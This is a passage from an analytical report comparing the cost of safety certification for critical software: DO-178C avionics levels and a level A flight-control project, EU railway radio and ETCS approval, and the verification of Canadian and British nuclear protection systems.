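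Koopman cautions that the study contains other, less pessimistic cost models. *Functional Safety*, the engineering firm Solcept's guide to estimating effort, seems to include one of them in its comparison of published multipliers. Solcept attributes the figures to the avionics maker Rockwell Collins, and the source appears to be the same study. According to Solcept, that source has level C costing 54% more than level D, and level B 43% more than level C. Level B would then cost 2.2 times as much as level D, whereas the study's lines-per-day ranges imply more than three times. Solcept also points out that the figures rest on "industry averages" of unknown origin. Rockwell Collins may have had excellent records, but outsiders can't check them.

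The study has been repeated more widely than its evidence justifies. Solcept estimates 400 to 2,500 hours per thousand lines for levels A and B, and 125 to 500 for levels C and D. Its table of references lists these numbers as a conversion of Koopman's post, so they are not independent support for the Eurocontrol ranges. Two of the other columns in that table come from a single consultant, whose estimate the Rockwell Collins authors had also adjusted. Three websites that roughly agree may therefore draw on only one or two sources.

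### What consultants and vendors quote

The consultant Vance Hilderman, whose firm, AFuzion, sells training and advice on DO-178C, compares costs in his white paper *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits*. His baseline is medium-quality software, such as good financial or consumer products, from companies between levels 2 and 3 on the successor to the maturity scale. He estimates that level D costs 15% more than this baseline and level C 35% more than level D. He says moving from level C to level B should in theory add 50% to 70%, but adds much less in practice. Solcept, working from the same white paper, puts the increase at 10%. Hilderman calls the difference between level B and level A software "quite minor".

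Multiplying the steps gives 1.15 × 1.35 = 1.55 for level C and about 1.7 for level B, with level A slightly higher. Yet Hilderman writes in the same paper that DO-178C raises initial software engineering costs by 25% to 40%. That range is too low for level C, which by his own figures costs 55% more than the baseline, and lower still than his figures for levels B and A. An average over many projects could fall in that range if most of the software was level D, but Hilderman doesn't say that he means an average. The lower figure is also more useful to a firm whose potential customers are worried about the price.

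His explanation of why level B should cost little more than level C is still worth taking seriously. At level C, a team must already write detailed low-level requirements and test every one of them. Those tests exercise 80% to 90% or more of the branches in the code, so the team already has most of the decision coverage that level B requires. By contrast, the step from level D to level C adds low-level requirements testing, full statement coverage, and checks of the design and code against written standards. The number of objectives in DO-178C also rises most at that step.

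It fits the Eurocontrol ranges much less well, since they show the cost nearly doubling from level C to level B and roughly doubling again at level A. Perhaps Hilderman's clients organise their tests efficiently and the companies behind the Eurocontrol ranges did not, or perhaps the programs were different. A count of objectives can't show why the figures differ, because one objective may take an afternoon and another may take ten people a year.

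According to figures from the avionics manufacturer Rockwell Collins, as reported by Solcept, the consultant Hilderman's estimate of 25% to 40% was too low by 75 to 150 percentage points. On that basis, Solcept puts level D software at 2.0 to 2.9 times the baseline, compared with Hilderman's 1.15. Rockwell Collins should know manufacturers' costs better than a consultant does, but a company that may have to pay for a new radio also has a reason to report that certification is expensive.

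The cost multiplier for the highest levels depends on the baseline, as Solcept's own rules of thumb show. For software and electronics together, they assign a relative cost of 1 to normal product development, 3 to structured development with requirements and some tests, 5 to levels D and C (and SIL 1 and 2), and 7 to levels B and A (and SIL 3 and 4). By these figures, the highest levels cost seven times as much as normal development, 2.3 times as much as structured development, and 1.4 times as much as the lower safety levels. Solcept fitted these simple numbers to published ones and recommends them only for rough calculations.

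Its comparison also includes an estimate that the highest integrity level for cars costs at least ten times as much as a merely functional system. It quotes Coverity, a maker of code-analysis tools, for a DO-178 certification cost of $25 to $100 per line, or $2.5 million to $10 million for 100,000 lines. Coverity has a reason to make testing sound expensive, since it sells tools that promise to reduce the cost.

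Hilderman also argues that following the standard recovers some of its cost. He says that products developed under DO-178 have 80% to 90% fewer returns, and that most modules should be at least 70% reusable. He gives no data for the figure on returns, but if it is right, avionics makers have a strong private reason to follow the standard even without a mandate. He also says that starting from scratch is quicker unless at least 80% of a component can stay unchanged, so his figure for reuse is less encouraging than it sounds.

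### A level A project with recorded hours

All these figures are averages or rules of thumb. There is also a published record of one actual level A project at a Brazilian company, given the pseudonym Harpia. The project was the fly-by-wire software for an aircraft programme, which carries the pilot's commands to the control surfaces by computer. Harpia had about 200 software engineers, had been in business for more than 20 years, and had done one similar project before. It wrote the control laws, the test functions and the failure handling, while an American supplier wrote the software that connects these to the hardware.

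The work lasted 54 months, from June 2013 to December 2017, and took 270,560 hours to produce about 170,000 source lines of code. That is about 1.6 hours per line, or five lines per eight-hour day, which is in the lower half of the Eurocontrol range of 3 to 12 lines a day for level A. The team grew from seven people during planning to 40 during design and 55 during verification. It was largest during verification because 43 of the 71 objectives that DO-178C sets for level A concern verification.

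The company had used COCOMO II to plan the project, so the model's estimate can also be compared with the actual effort. Harpia's engineers expected 140 thousand source lines of code. They chose the highest available ratings for reliability and documentation and the least flexible rating for conformity to requirements. The model estimated 1,257 person-months over 30.6 months, but the project took 1,780 person-months.

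The record gives the error as 40%, but its own formula, which divides the difference of 523 person-months by the actual effort, gives 29%. The 40% probably came from dividing by the estimate instead, which gives 42%.

More than half of the error came from underestimating the program's size. With the true size of 170 KSLOC and every rating unchanged, the formula gives about 1,560 person-months, 12% less than the actual figure. The explanation in the record is that COCOMO II doesn't cover activities such as requirements reviews, code reviews and independent checking under DO-178C. But those activities can account for at most the remaining 220 person-months, because writing 30,000 more lines than expected would cause an overrun on any kind of software.

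Even the 220 may have another explanation. The planners had rated the schedule as compressed to 85% of its normal length, which has a multiplier of 1.14, but left that multiplier out of their effort figure. Including it, along with the true size, gives 1,778 person-months, two fewer than the project took. This close match shouldn't be taken at face value, because a project that ran for 54 months instead of 31 can hardly count as compressed. But it does show how sensitive the result is to just one of the model's 22 subjective ratings.

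The hours per line are uncertain because the record doesn't make clear whether the 270,560 hours include the American supplier's staff. The planners applied the model to the whole application, including the supplier's part. If the 170 KSLOC include the supplier's code but the hours exclude its staff, the true number of hours per line was higher. The record also gives the peak team as 48 engineers in one place and 55 in another.

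Harpia also used code generators qualified under the avionics rules for software tools. COCOMO II counts the instructions that engineers give to a generator, not the lines it produces. If some of the 170 KSLOC came from a generator, the engineers wrote fewer lines by hand and spent more than 1.6 hours on each, on average.

### One project, several baselines

Harpia's record shows how much the multiplier for a single project depends on what the project is compared with. For the same 170 KSLOC, with the same people and complexity but ordinary reliability, documentation and flexibility, the COCOMO formula gives about 910 person-months, or ten lines per person per day. These changes reduce the estimate by a factor of about 1.72.

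Koopman says from his own experience that well-run, experienced teams can write up to 16 lines a day of solid embedded software that is critical to a mission but not to human life. The Eurocontrol range for level D is higher still.

| Baseline | Lines per day | Multiplier for Harpia's level A software |
|---|---|---|
| COCOMO II estimate for the same program with ordinary ratings | 10 | 2 |
| Koopman's well-run team on software that is not life-critical | up to 16 | up to 3 |
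| Eurocontrol range for level D | 25–64 | 5–13 |

The level D row looks suspicious. COCOMO II's average project of 100 KSLOC, with no special safety requirements, produces about nine lines a day. Teams writing certified avionics, even at the lowest certified level, seem unlikely to work three to seven times as fast. Either the Eurocontrol figures for level D leave out work that COCOMO includes, or they come from much simpler programs. In both cases, the ratio of five to eight between levels A and D overstates the cost of raising a given program from level D to level A.

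The right baseline for judging demand is what the company would have done without the rule, called *a* in the floor argument. No manufacturer would treat flight control software as a minor matter if the authorities stopped checking it, since one crash could ruin the company. It would probably aim for something like Koopman's good embedded software, and perhaps well above it. Two to three is therefore a more sensible multiplier than five to eight for what level A adds to such a program. It also gives an upper limit on the hours spent on compliance, because some of the additional work would have happened anyway. For Harpia's 270,560 hours, the limit is about 135,000 hours with a multiplier of two and about 180,000 with a multiplier of three.

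This reasoning works less well for products whose failures are less serious. Without a rule, a supplier of cabin equipment might do very little documentation and testing. Almost all of the modest extra cost of reaching level D or C would then be compliance spending.

### Why level A programs are different

Even a perfect record of hours wouldn't show what the level itself costs, because the level depends on what the software does. Level D goes to functions whose failure is a nuisance. Level A goes to functions such as flight control, which have strict timing, complicated mathematics and many interactions with hardware, so they would take longer to program at any level. Solcept notes that complexity largely determines where a project falls within its ranges, and that signal-processing code easily reaches or exceeds the upper end.

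Companies also choose how much of their code to put at the highest level. VTT, Finland's technical research centre, advises developers to separate safety-critical code from standard code and keep the critical part small, partly because larger programs contain more defects per line. Solcept gives similar advice and says its factors apply only to the safety-related part of a product. A supplier that follows this advice ends up with a small core of difficult code that costs a lot per line, surrounded by easier code that costs little. The ratio of the two costs per line exaggerates the effect of the level, because the core code is also more difficult. The total cost of the product may hardly rise.

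Another selection effect makes the highest levels look cheaper than they are. Companies that take on level A work tend to have experienced staff and established tools, while those that would find it most expensive stay away or subcontract. Harpia's annual staff turnover was less than 3%, which saved it 19% of its effort, as estimated with COCOMO, compared with a company with normal turnover.

A clean measurement of the cost difference between levels would need two equally skilled teams to write the same program to different levels, which would be expensive. Short of that, the best evidence would be records from a company that had to raise an existing product by a level. Solcept expects raising the level to cost nearly as much as developing the software again, because the safety requirements usually force a thorough restructuring of the code.

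The literature doesn't settle how much the highest software levels cost. Wong, Demel and colleagues (2011) asked in *Safe Software* whether safe software costs more to develop. They found many standards but no consensus on how to achieve safety assurance cost-effectively.

### Costs outside the software

Software multipliers leave out much of what the highest levels cost, including redundant hardware. Hilderman notes that a level A system has to be 100 times as reliable as a level B system, and that most of this improvement has to come from the system's architecture, chiefly from redundancy, which greatly increases the product's cost. Broken hardware is very unlikely to make two independent computers fail in the same hour, but if both run the same program, a mistake in it will make both fail. Redundancy therefore does little about faulty software unless the company also pays for a second,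 different program.

A company pays for certified software once, but pays for redundant hardware in every unit. In the invented display example, certification cost $20 million. Adding $20,000 of redundant hardware to each of the 1,000 displays would cost another $20 million, which would not be counted in hours per line of code. This is one way Hilderman can be right that level A software costs little more than level B software, even if an airline finds level A equipment far more expensive.

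The cost of meeting DO-254, the standard for airborne hardware, also depends on more than the level. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Estimating the effort and cost of a DO-254 program*, preparing for audits and dealing with the findings takes much of the time, so military programmes typically need less effort. Approval by more than one authority can add work, because what satisfies one may need changes for another. Engineers' pay also varies, so the same hours can cost quite different amounts. At the $50 an hour that Solcept assumes in its conversions, Harpia's software cost about $80 a line, or $13.5 million in all. That falls within Coverity's range, but twice the hourly rate would put it well above.

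Aviation Week's *What Is The Certification Tipping Point?* reports that certification had for the first time cost Rockwell Collins more than product development. It attributes this to the hurdles of multinational approval and to increasingly integrated and connected cockpits. The total would then be more than twice the cost of development alone, which is similar to the multiplier of two to three for Harpia. The comparison is loose because Harpia's hours include testing and reviews that an avionics maker might book as either development or certification, and because Rockwell Collins's figure covers whole products, not just their software.

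### What carries over to SIL 4 railway software

None of these multipliers comes from railway projects under EN 50128. Solcept's comparison covers standards for cars, machinery, medical devices and household appliances, but not EN 50128. The figures for IEC 61508 don't transfer easily to EN 50128, because the two standards treat the top level differently. Under IEC 61508, each level adds to a list of "highly recommended" techniques, which a team can omit only if the assessor agrees with its reasons. SIL 3 adds techniques such as fault tree analysis and structure-based testing. SIL 4 adds techniques such as formal proofs and formal methods for requirements and design, which could make the last step expensive, although the cost of proof depends heavily on the tools and the problem.

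The software techniques in the railway standard change only between SIL 2 and SIL 3, so SIL 4 software should cost about the same as SIL 3 software, and nearly all the extra cost should come with the step from SIL 2 to SIL 3. Solcept's factors suggest that SIL 3 software costs about 1.4 times as much as SIL 2 software. The Eurocontrol ranges suggest nearly twice as much, if SIL 3 resembles level B and SIL 2 resembles level C. Both estimates rely on an analogy with other industries, and neither includes the cost of the hardware, the safety case or approval of the whole vehicle.

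## What approval costs in railway projects

Before a modified train can return to service in the EU, the operator may need four kinds of organisation to accept the change. A notified body checks it against the EU's technical specifications, a designated body checks it against national rules, and an assessment body reviews the company's risk analysis. Then the EU Agency for Railways (ERA) or a national safety authority grants the authorisation. This process can cost more than the equipment, even for a new radio.

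### Replacing the train radio

Train drivers and signallers in Europe talk over GSM-R, the railways' own mobile network, which also carries train-control data on some lines. The railways plan to replace it by 2035 with a successor called FRMCS, so they have to refit 50,000 to 100,000 vehicles. *Intermediate Deliverable 2025* (2025) estimates the cost, but the working group that wrote it, at the EU's rail research partnership Europe's Rail, calls the figures preliminary. The FRMCS European Deployment Group's *Working Plan 2026* (2026) still lists work on the cost model among the tasks for 2026 and 2027.

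The group assumes that equipment and installation cost €72,000 per driver's cab. It multiplies this by 1.6, because some vehicles have two cabs, to get about €115,000 per vehicle. The operator also has to get a prototype approved for each type of vehicle. The group assumes that conformity checks for each prototype cost €2.5 million and take 30 months, and that authorisation then costs €0.5 million and takes six months. With one prototype for every 20 vehicles, approval costs €150,000 per vehicle, or €1.30 for every euro spent on equipment and installation.

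Smaller costs include radio compatibility tests, at €50,000 to €300,000 per prototype, and a €1,000 certificate of conformity to the approved type for each later vehicle. An idle vehicle costs €2,400 a day. The group also expects 13% of vehicles to need a €400,000 upgrade to their train-control equipment.

The group estimates a total of €3.5 billion to €7 billion for a fleet of 10,000 vehicles, and attributes 45% to 70% of it to certification, authorisation and idle vehicles. A rough calculation from its assumptions gives €3.2 billion to €3.4 billion, about half of it for approval. This includes €1.15 billion for radios, €0.52 billion for train-control upgrades and €1.5 billion for approval of 500 prototypes, plus tests and fees.

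The rest of the group's total must be the cost of idle vehicles, which would be about €0.3 billion at the lower end and €3.6 billion at the upper end. At the group's daily cost, that is 11 or 150 idle days per vehicle, though the group doesn't give a number of days itself. It concludes that idle time is the main reason for the high cost, but on this reconstruction that is true only towards the top of the range. Some of the idle time also has nothing to do with approval, because a vehicle can't run while technicians are fitting the radio.

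### How much depends on the size of the fleet

The €3 million per prototype is also a rough estimate. The group started from survey ranges of €2 million to €5 million and one to four years, chose a figure, and split it between checks and authorisation in proportion to the time each takes. Nobody seems to have measured the two costs separately. Most of the values in ERA's *Standard Inputs for Economic Analysis in Rail*, an inventory of railway costs, come from anonymous company surveys of this kind, and ERA warns that it can't guarantee their accuracy.

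The number of vehicles that share a prototype matters even more. The group's average of 20 covers vehicles ranging from track-maintenance machines, which are often one of a kind, to suburban trains built in large numbers. For the Swedish Transport Administration, Lemoine, Sevefjord and colleagues counted 990 vehicles of 60 types, or about 16.5 per type (*ERTMS cost analysis and strategy*). SNCF, the French national railway, had 5,000 vehicles of 132 types when it changed its radios, or about 38 per type. According to Railway Gazette, the German freight operator DB Cargo received a grant for ten prototype locomotives for a fleet of up to 750. The Swedish and German counts concern train-control equipment, but the same calculation applies to radios.

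| Fleet | Vehicles per type | Approval cost per vehicle at €2m per type | At €3m per type | At €5m per type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish vehicles | 16.5 | €121,000 | €182,000 | €303,000 |
| EU-Rail's assumption | 20 | €100,000 | €150,000 | €250,000 |
| SNCF | 38 | €53,000 | €79,000 | €132,000 |
| DB Cargo | 75 | €27,000 | €40,000 | €67,000 |

In mixed fleets with many small series, approval therefore costs more than the €115,000 of equipment, unless each approval is at the low end of the range. For an operator with long series, approval costs less than the equipment but is still a large expense.

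### Experience with the previous radio

Many operators recently had to replace their GSM-R radios with interference-resistant models so that phone companies could provide 4G along the tracks. The working group collected several accounts of these replacements.

In Germany, 114 participants in a government-funded replacement programme answered a survey in 2023, 93 of them from train operators. Asked an open question about the main problems, 40% mentioned authorisation and certification, 32% deliveries and 19% funding. Ninety per cent thought the amount of work required of applicants was inappropriate, and only 56% of authorisations arrived roughly on time. These are the opinions of companies that had to do the paperwork, so they are good evidence that the work was a burden but weaker evidence that it was unnecessary.

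SNCF bought the same radio module for its whole fleet but faced a separate authorisation case for each of its 132 vehicle types, even though 90% of them used the module only for voice. Its engineers sorted the types into 12 categories, according to features such as the height of the electronics rack and whether the radio also served train control, so SNCF needed 12 certificates from the notified body instead of 132. The law did not allow it to merge the authorisations in the same way. The working group estimates that merging them would cut the combined cost of conformity checks and authorisation to less than a third.

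A leasing company that began replacing the radios in its locomotives in 2022 had a German subsidy capped at the cost of the radio system, about €30,000 per locomotive. Its costs averaged more than three times the subsidy, mainly because of certification and authorisation. Unexpected demands, some from national authorities, added €150,000 to €200,000 for each type. In one case, ERA and some national authorities had indicated that a simple radio swap needed no independent safety assessment. Slovakia's authority asked for one after the target date for the decision had passed, ERA reversed its position, and the project was delayed by more than six months. In Italy, the designated body insisted on auditing workshops that the notified body had already audited. After a type was approved, each remaining vehicle took 5 to 10 days to upgrade, and the wait for permission to return to service fell from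 about a week to between one and three days.

Approval was easier for SNCF when it first introduced GSM-R, between 2006 and 2016, before the EU reformed its approval rules. SNCF judged that adding a radio that worked on both the old and new networks was not a significant modification, and the French safety authority agreed. SNCF tested prototypes in ordinary service, obtained a supplier certificate for each software version, and equipped the rest of the fleet. Then it informed the authority by letter. The working group says nobody reported a safety event connected with this approach.

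This is a rare example of what a railway does when it has more freedom. SNCF still tested the radios and wanted evidence from the supplier, but it didn't pay outsiders to examine every type of train. In terms of the floor argument, it preferred some assurance, but less than the current minimum. The comparison is imperfect because the first radios could fall back on the old network, and a lack of reported events is weak evidence about rare accidents.

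### The price of acceptance

Very little of this money pays for a higher integrity level. The working group expects 87% of vehicles to need the new radio only for voice, and proposes letting operators treat its installation in those vehicles as unrelated to safety.

It also calculates what would happen if each prototype served 200 vehicles instead of 20, with the same radio and software. The cost of approval would fall from €150,000 to €15,000 per vehicle, and the total for the fleet of 10,000 would fall to between €2 billion and €4 billion.

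The group estimates that installing FRMCS equipment beside 70,000 km of track would cost €3.5 billion to €9.1 billion, while approval would cost a few hundred thousand euros per country, because one authorisation can cover a whole network. If approval cost €500,000 in each of 25 countries, it would add €12.5 million, or less than 0.4% of the lower installation estimate. Approving the same radio system on trains is expensive mainly because operators have to repeat the process for each type of train.

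Some repeated checks have a technical purpose. A radio that works in one locomotive may disturb the electronics of another, so someone has to check each kind of installation. The leasing company complained that authorities examined every interface in depth even though both the radio and the locomotive already had certificates.

The group's proposals also hint at what operators would do without the rules. It wants applicants to be able to declare that they have integrated the radio correctly, without using a notified body. For trains with automatic train control, it suggests that companies recognised by an authority could authorise their own changes. Operators would still pay to produce the evidence, but not to have an outsider accept it. They would be unlikely to ask for this if they valued independent assessment for its own sake. Suppliers make a similar complaint in International Railway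 Journal's *Stamping out cost drivers* (2025), which lists compulsory third-party assessment among the things that make authorisation complicated and expensive. Both groups would save money if the rules changed, but passengers might well prefer to keep the outside assessor.

### Train control at SIL 4

The European Train Control System (ETCS) is a better example of what high integrity costs. Its on-board computer stores the limits on how far and how fast the train may go, and slows the train if it exceeds them. A wrong calculation could cause a collision, so SIL 4 requirements apply. In *ETCS on-board cost drivers, supplier's view*, Villaro and Voss (2026), writing for the suppliers CAF and Siemens, say that any proposal to add a module should undergo a cost-benefit analysis that accounts for SIL 4 and the cost of the hardware.

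The European Commission's *Authorising the use of unit contributions to support the deployment of ERTMS* (2021) lists the unit costs used for the EU's ETCS grants. These costs cover design, hardware, software, testing, verification, authorisation and project management. The last column below is calculated from the first two.

| Vehicle refitted with ETCS | First of its type | Each later vehicle | Average over 20 vehicles |
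|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised in several countries | €2,509,000 | €255,000 | €368,000 |
| Authorised in one country | €1,352,000 | €273,000 | €327,000 |

The first vehicle for international use costs almost €1.2 million more than one for a single country, although both must meet the same integrity level. Part of the difference is for engineering, because an international train has to work with several countries' systems, and the rest is for additional approvals. CINEA's *Railway transport cluster* (2024) shows the same pattern in the grants the agency manages, which are €900,000 for the first international vehicle and €110,000 for each later one.

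Fitting ETCS to a new train during manufacture costs €100,000, according to the Commission. That price includes software developed to SIL 4, so it suggests a rough limit on how much of the cost of SIL 4 development a supplier recovers from each train. The limit is uncertain because suppliers may recover some of that cost through prototypes or maintenance contracts. If Solcept's factor of 1.4 applied to the whole €100,000, SIL 4 would add about €29,000 per train compared with SIL 2.

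An older study by UIC, the international railway union, is broadly consistent with this limit. It found that an on-board unit cost €430,000 on average over its life, and that research and development made up 15% to 19% of life-cycle costs, which would be about €65,000 to €82,000 per unit. This covers all development work, so the safety evidence must have cost less.

### How much goes to the safety case and assessment

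A safety case is the documented argument and evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The closest published figure for its share of project cost comes from a study by the consultancies EY and Ineco for the European Commission, reported in Railway PRO's *Only 19% of vehicles are equipped with onboard ETCS in the EU*. The study divides the cost of an on-board ETCS project into design (20–30%), implementation (40–50%) and authorisation (20–30%). The average cost of a refit rose from €450,000 per vehicle in 2018 to €900,000 in 2022. At the 2022 average, authorisation costs €180,000 to €270,000 per vehicle, several times the estimated €29,000 for the higher integrity level.

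The costs of authorisation and the safety case overlap only partly. Engineers write much of the safety case while designing the installation, so some of its cost probably belongs to the design share. The supplier's original SIL 4 development is included in the price of the equipment. The authorisation share may also include fees and tests unrelated to integrity. It is therefore reasonable to say that acceptance accounts for a fifth to a third of a typical project's cost, but not to apply that range to the safety case.

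ETCS remained a SIL 4 system while refit costs doubled, so the integrity level can't explain the increase. Railway Supply's *The cost of retrofitting trains with ETCS has doubled* reports that different national requirements prevent companies from reusing certified solutions, and that certification can take up to four years. It also lists weak competition among suppliers, inflation and a shortage of skilled staff. The list doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

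Vehicles need repeated tests to show that their ETCS equipment works with the equipment beside the track. IRG-Rail, the group of European rail regulators, reports that each type of test costs an operator about €600,000 to €800,000 in Italy. Networks generally have a different test type for each section and supplier, and sometimes several for the same supplier. The working group's range for these tests is lower, at €300,000 to €700,000. On small fleets, one-off costs can exceed €1 million even for a locomotive that stays in one country.

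According to IRG-Rail, trains and track equipment may fail to work together because of design errors, gaps in the specifications, different interpretations of them or incorrect installation. These tests may find a fault that correct safety cases for the train and the track equipment would miss. Still, operators pay for the tests repeatedly, largely because every country and supplier built its track equipment a little differently.

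Some of the cost does come from the safety case. Most trains refitted with ETCS must also work with a country's older train-protection system, and engineers have to show that the two can operate safely on the same train. In *How to achieve a cost-efficient approach when deploying ERTMS*, Stadlbauer and du Plessis (2024) attribute high on-board costs partly to this requirement, citing complicated interfaces and a "difficult safety case". Removing the older systems would make the safety case easier without lowering the integrity level.

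Villaro and Voss describe a related cost that grows with each customer-specific version of a product. The supplier has to analyse, test and assess each version, then keep it for more than 30 years. During that time, each version adds testing and assessment to every new development. A supplier with ten versions may therefore have to repeat part of its assessment ten times after one change to the common software. Villaro and Voss were responding to the claim that ETCS is expensive because competition among suppliers is limited, so they had a reason to emphasise customers' demands. Participants from across the industry listed both causes in ERA's *How to optimise cost for the ERTMS Lifecycle for Trackside and On-board?* (2024), along with national approvals, the number of tests and the time that vehicles spend out of service.

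### Interlockings and track equipment

An interlocking, the classic trackside SIL 4 system, prevents signallers, or the computers that assist them, from setting conflicting routes. In the Commission's 2021 figures, it costs €196,000 per kilometre of double track on ordinary lines and €1.36 million in large urban junctions, though the urban figures come from only 11 projects. The sevenfold difference must come mostly from the number of points, signals and possible routes, since the function is equally critical in both places.

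The price of ETCS track equipment also varies widely, from about €60,000 to over €370,000 per kilometre in the European Commission's *Case study on ERTMS*. The radio-based version cost about two thirds more than the simpler one. Equipping a whole network at once could reduce the cost per kilometre by up to 45%, although Denmark did this and paid 60% more than other countries. Neither of the Commission's studies lists the cost of the safety case or the assessor's fees separately. Metros use an equivalent of ETCS called communications-based train control, which they usually buy for a whole line under one contract, so outsiders can rarely see what its safety case costs.

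*Standard Inputs for economic analyses* (Potenza, 2026), presented at an ERA conference in April, says that there was no reliable EU-wide reference data on railway unit costs and that companies often keep their figures confidential. *Cost of Non-Standardisation* (2026), from EIM, the association of railway infrastructure managers, also says that missing data and the lack of a common way to measure costs prevent a precise assessment. ERA planned to survey the industry about ETCS costs and processes between June and September 2026 and publish the results by the end of the year, which may provide better figures.

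## What nuclear plants pay for digital control and protection

A train operator pays for approval again with each type of vehicle, whereas a nuclear plant owner may need approval for a new protection system only once in decades. However, the whole power station can stand idle until the regulator approves the system.

A reactor protection system monitors pressure, coolant flow, neutron levels and other measurements, and shuts the reactor down if they pass set limits. These decisions are simple, so the program can be short. At the Darlington plant in Ontario, the current software for one of the two shutdown systems has only 84 inputs and 27 outputs. Such software is still expensive because independent reviewers have to check all of it, regulators want a second system that can't fail in the same way, and a disagreement over either can keep a finished plant from earning money.

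### Why one good system isn't enough

Darlington's requirements allow each shutdown system to be out of action for less than a thousandth of the time, or about nine hours a year. If the two systems fail independently, both will be unavailable about a millionth of the time. But if one failure in a hundred disables both because the systems share a mistake, both will be unavailable about a hundred-thousandth of the time, which is ten times as long. Further work on either system then achieves little unless it removes the shared mistakes.

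As with redundant flight computers, running the same program twice doesn't help. The usual remedy is diversity, which means building the second system with different technology and preferably with different people. Darlington's first system drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and its second injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. The two systems use different makes of computer and different programming languages. The owner has to pay for both systems and for separate safety evidence for each.

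### Darlington

*An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993) gives the fullest public account of the cost, drawing on interviews with the people involved. Ontario Hydro, the provincial utility, expected to save about C$1 million by using computers instead of hardwired logic. The Atomic Energy Control Board, then Canada's nuclear regulator, did not object to this in principle in 1982. Its auditors became less comfortable in 1985, when they found that the developers had departed from their own software plan and started coding before issuing the specification.

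In 1987 the Board hired the computer scientist David Parnas, who judged the software inadequate and recommended redesigning it. Ontario Hydro refused, arguing that the code had a good history and that rewriting it could introduce new errors. Yet the utility's own internal review in 1988 concluded that the software didn't meet its original design standards and compared poorly with the intent of IEC 880, the forerunner of IEC 60880. This is rare direct evidence about what the floor argument calls *a*, the rigour a company chooses for itself, because Ontario Hydro fell short of the standard even though it had a reactor to lose and an extensive testing programme.

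The two sides settled on a line-by-line inspection in 1989. One group rewrote the requirements as mathematical tables. Another worked backwards from the code, producing a table for each routine that gave its outputs directly in terms of its inputs. A third group then compared the tables. A table might list the power limit that applies for each combination of buttons the operator has pressed. In a later version of the method, the conditions in a table must cover every case and never overlap, so analysts can spot a forgotten combination without running the program.

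They did all this by hand, using Microsoft Excel to produce the tables for the code. At one point, 25 to 30 people worked on it. Alan Wassyng, a consultant hired for six weeks, stayed for nearly ten months. The specifications, code and proofs filled 25 three-inch binders for each system, and the inspection took an estimated 35 person-years.

The code is usually said to be 26,000 lines long. At that size, the inspection took about 2.5 hours per line, compared with 1.6 hours per line for all the work on Harpia's level A flight software. The true difference may be much larger, because when Craigen and colleagues asked for a precise count, they learned that only 2,547 of the first system's roughly 22,000 lines were executable and the rest were comments.

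The shutdown computers cost about C$16 million, including hardware. Ontario Hydro and its contractor spent C$4 million of this on verification. Craigen and colleagues report that the shutdown system caused an estimated delay of at least two to three months, and perhaps up to a year. Each month of delay cost the utility C$20 million in interest. The table compares the interest with the cost of the verification.

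| Delay caused by the software | Interest | Relative to the cost of verification |
|---|---|---|
| 6 days | C$4 million | 1 |
| 1 month | C$20 million | 5 |
| 2 months | C$40 million | 10 |
| 3 months | C$60 million | 15 |
| 12 months | C$240 million | 60 |

The verification work cost less than one week's interest, so Ontario Hydro would have gained by doubling the budget for it if that had brought the licence forward by a week. Extra money couldn't have saved much time, though, because the method was still changing as people used it and Archinoff, who led the comparison, said he could already choose from the best staff at the utility.

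The delay is the least certain number in this calculation. Parnas pointed out that vibration and faulty bearings also delayed the plant, so it might have started late even with perfect software. But a large error in this number would not change the conclusion, because verification would be the larger cost only if the software caused less than six days of delay.

By that stage, the spending is almost no evidence of how much the utility valued the inspection. Ontario Hydro considered going back to a hardwired system, but buying the specialised equipment would have taken a year and cost C$240 million in interest, so it would have paid for almost any inspection the Board asked for. Its engineers and those of Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), which developed the system, told Craigen and colleagues that they had achieved adequate quality without formal methods and needed those methods only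 to get the licence.

People who did the work disagreed about what it achieved. Dominic Chan, who led the rewriting of the requirements, found that step worthwhile but thought the proofs did little except convince the regulator. Rick Hohendorf, who led the work on the code, valued the exercise because without it nobody outside the development group would have examined the program closely. Parnas said it uncovered a major error that earlier tests and reviews had missed. Separately, the utility's consultant, Nancy Leveson, supervised an analysis that found no error that could cause a hazard but led to 42 changes in the code.

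The plant received its licence for full power in February 1990, on condition that Ontario Hydro later redesign the software to make it easier to maintain. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011) report in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* that the first licence allowed no changes to the shutdown software, because any change might have meant repeating the whole inspection. They call the delay "extremely costly".

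Ontario Hydro spent the following years writing its own standard and procedures with AECL, then rebuilt the software so that engineers could check it in stages. The regulator could then inspect a sample of the finished product, chosen afterwards, instead of all of it. *Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods in an Industrial Project* (Wassyng and Lawford, 2003) puts the new version of the first system at about 40,000 lines, including comments. Wassyng and Lawford had both worked as consultants on the project and had reason to favour the method, but the utility's investment is still informative. After an expensive late dispute with the regulator, it chose to pay for assurance early, partly to make approval predictable.

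### Britain's backup systems

The next British plant to rely on software, Sizewell B, was to have a non-computer backup, which avoided an argument about whether it needed one. In 1989, the energy minister Michael Spicer told Parliament that computers would run the primary protection system, which had to cope with every kind of fault, while a secondary system without computers would deal with the more likely faults (Hansard, 1989). The software still needed approval. In Hansard's *Sizewell B*, another minister said that the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate would not consent to its operation until the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case.

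The protection functions have about 100,000 unique lines of source code, excluding comments, according to a public document quoted on the blog The Shape of Code. Each of the system's redundant channels also has around 100,000 lines of configuration and calibration data. Analysts checked the program with MALPAS, a static analysis tool, which examines code without running it. At Darlington's rate of 2.5 hours per line, inspecting 100,000 lines would take about 135 person-years. The actual effort could be quite different, because MALPAS did some of the work that Darlington's analysts did by hand, and the two plants define a line differently.

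Hinkley Point C uses the EPR, a French-designed reactor that EDF and AREVA submitted for British approval in 2008 with control and protection systems based entirely on software. The two proposed platforms had come from the same company, so they could contain the same errors, and they were highly interconnected. Regulators in Britain, Finland and France published a joint statement asking for improvements. In Britain, EDF and AREVA agreed to add a hardwired backup, to let data flow only one way from the protection system to less important systems, and to claim lower reliability for the computers, which leaves the backup to supply the rest of the risk reduction. HSE, the safety regulator at the time, welcomed this response in its assessment.

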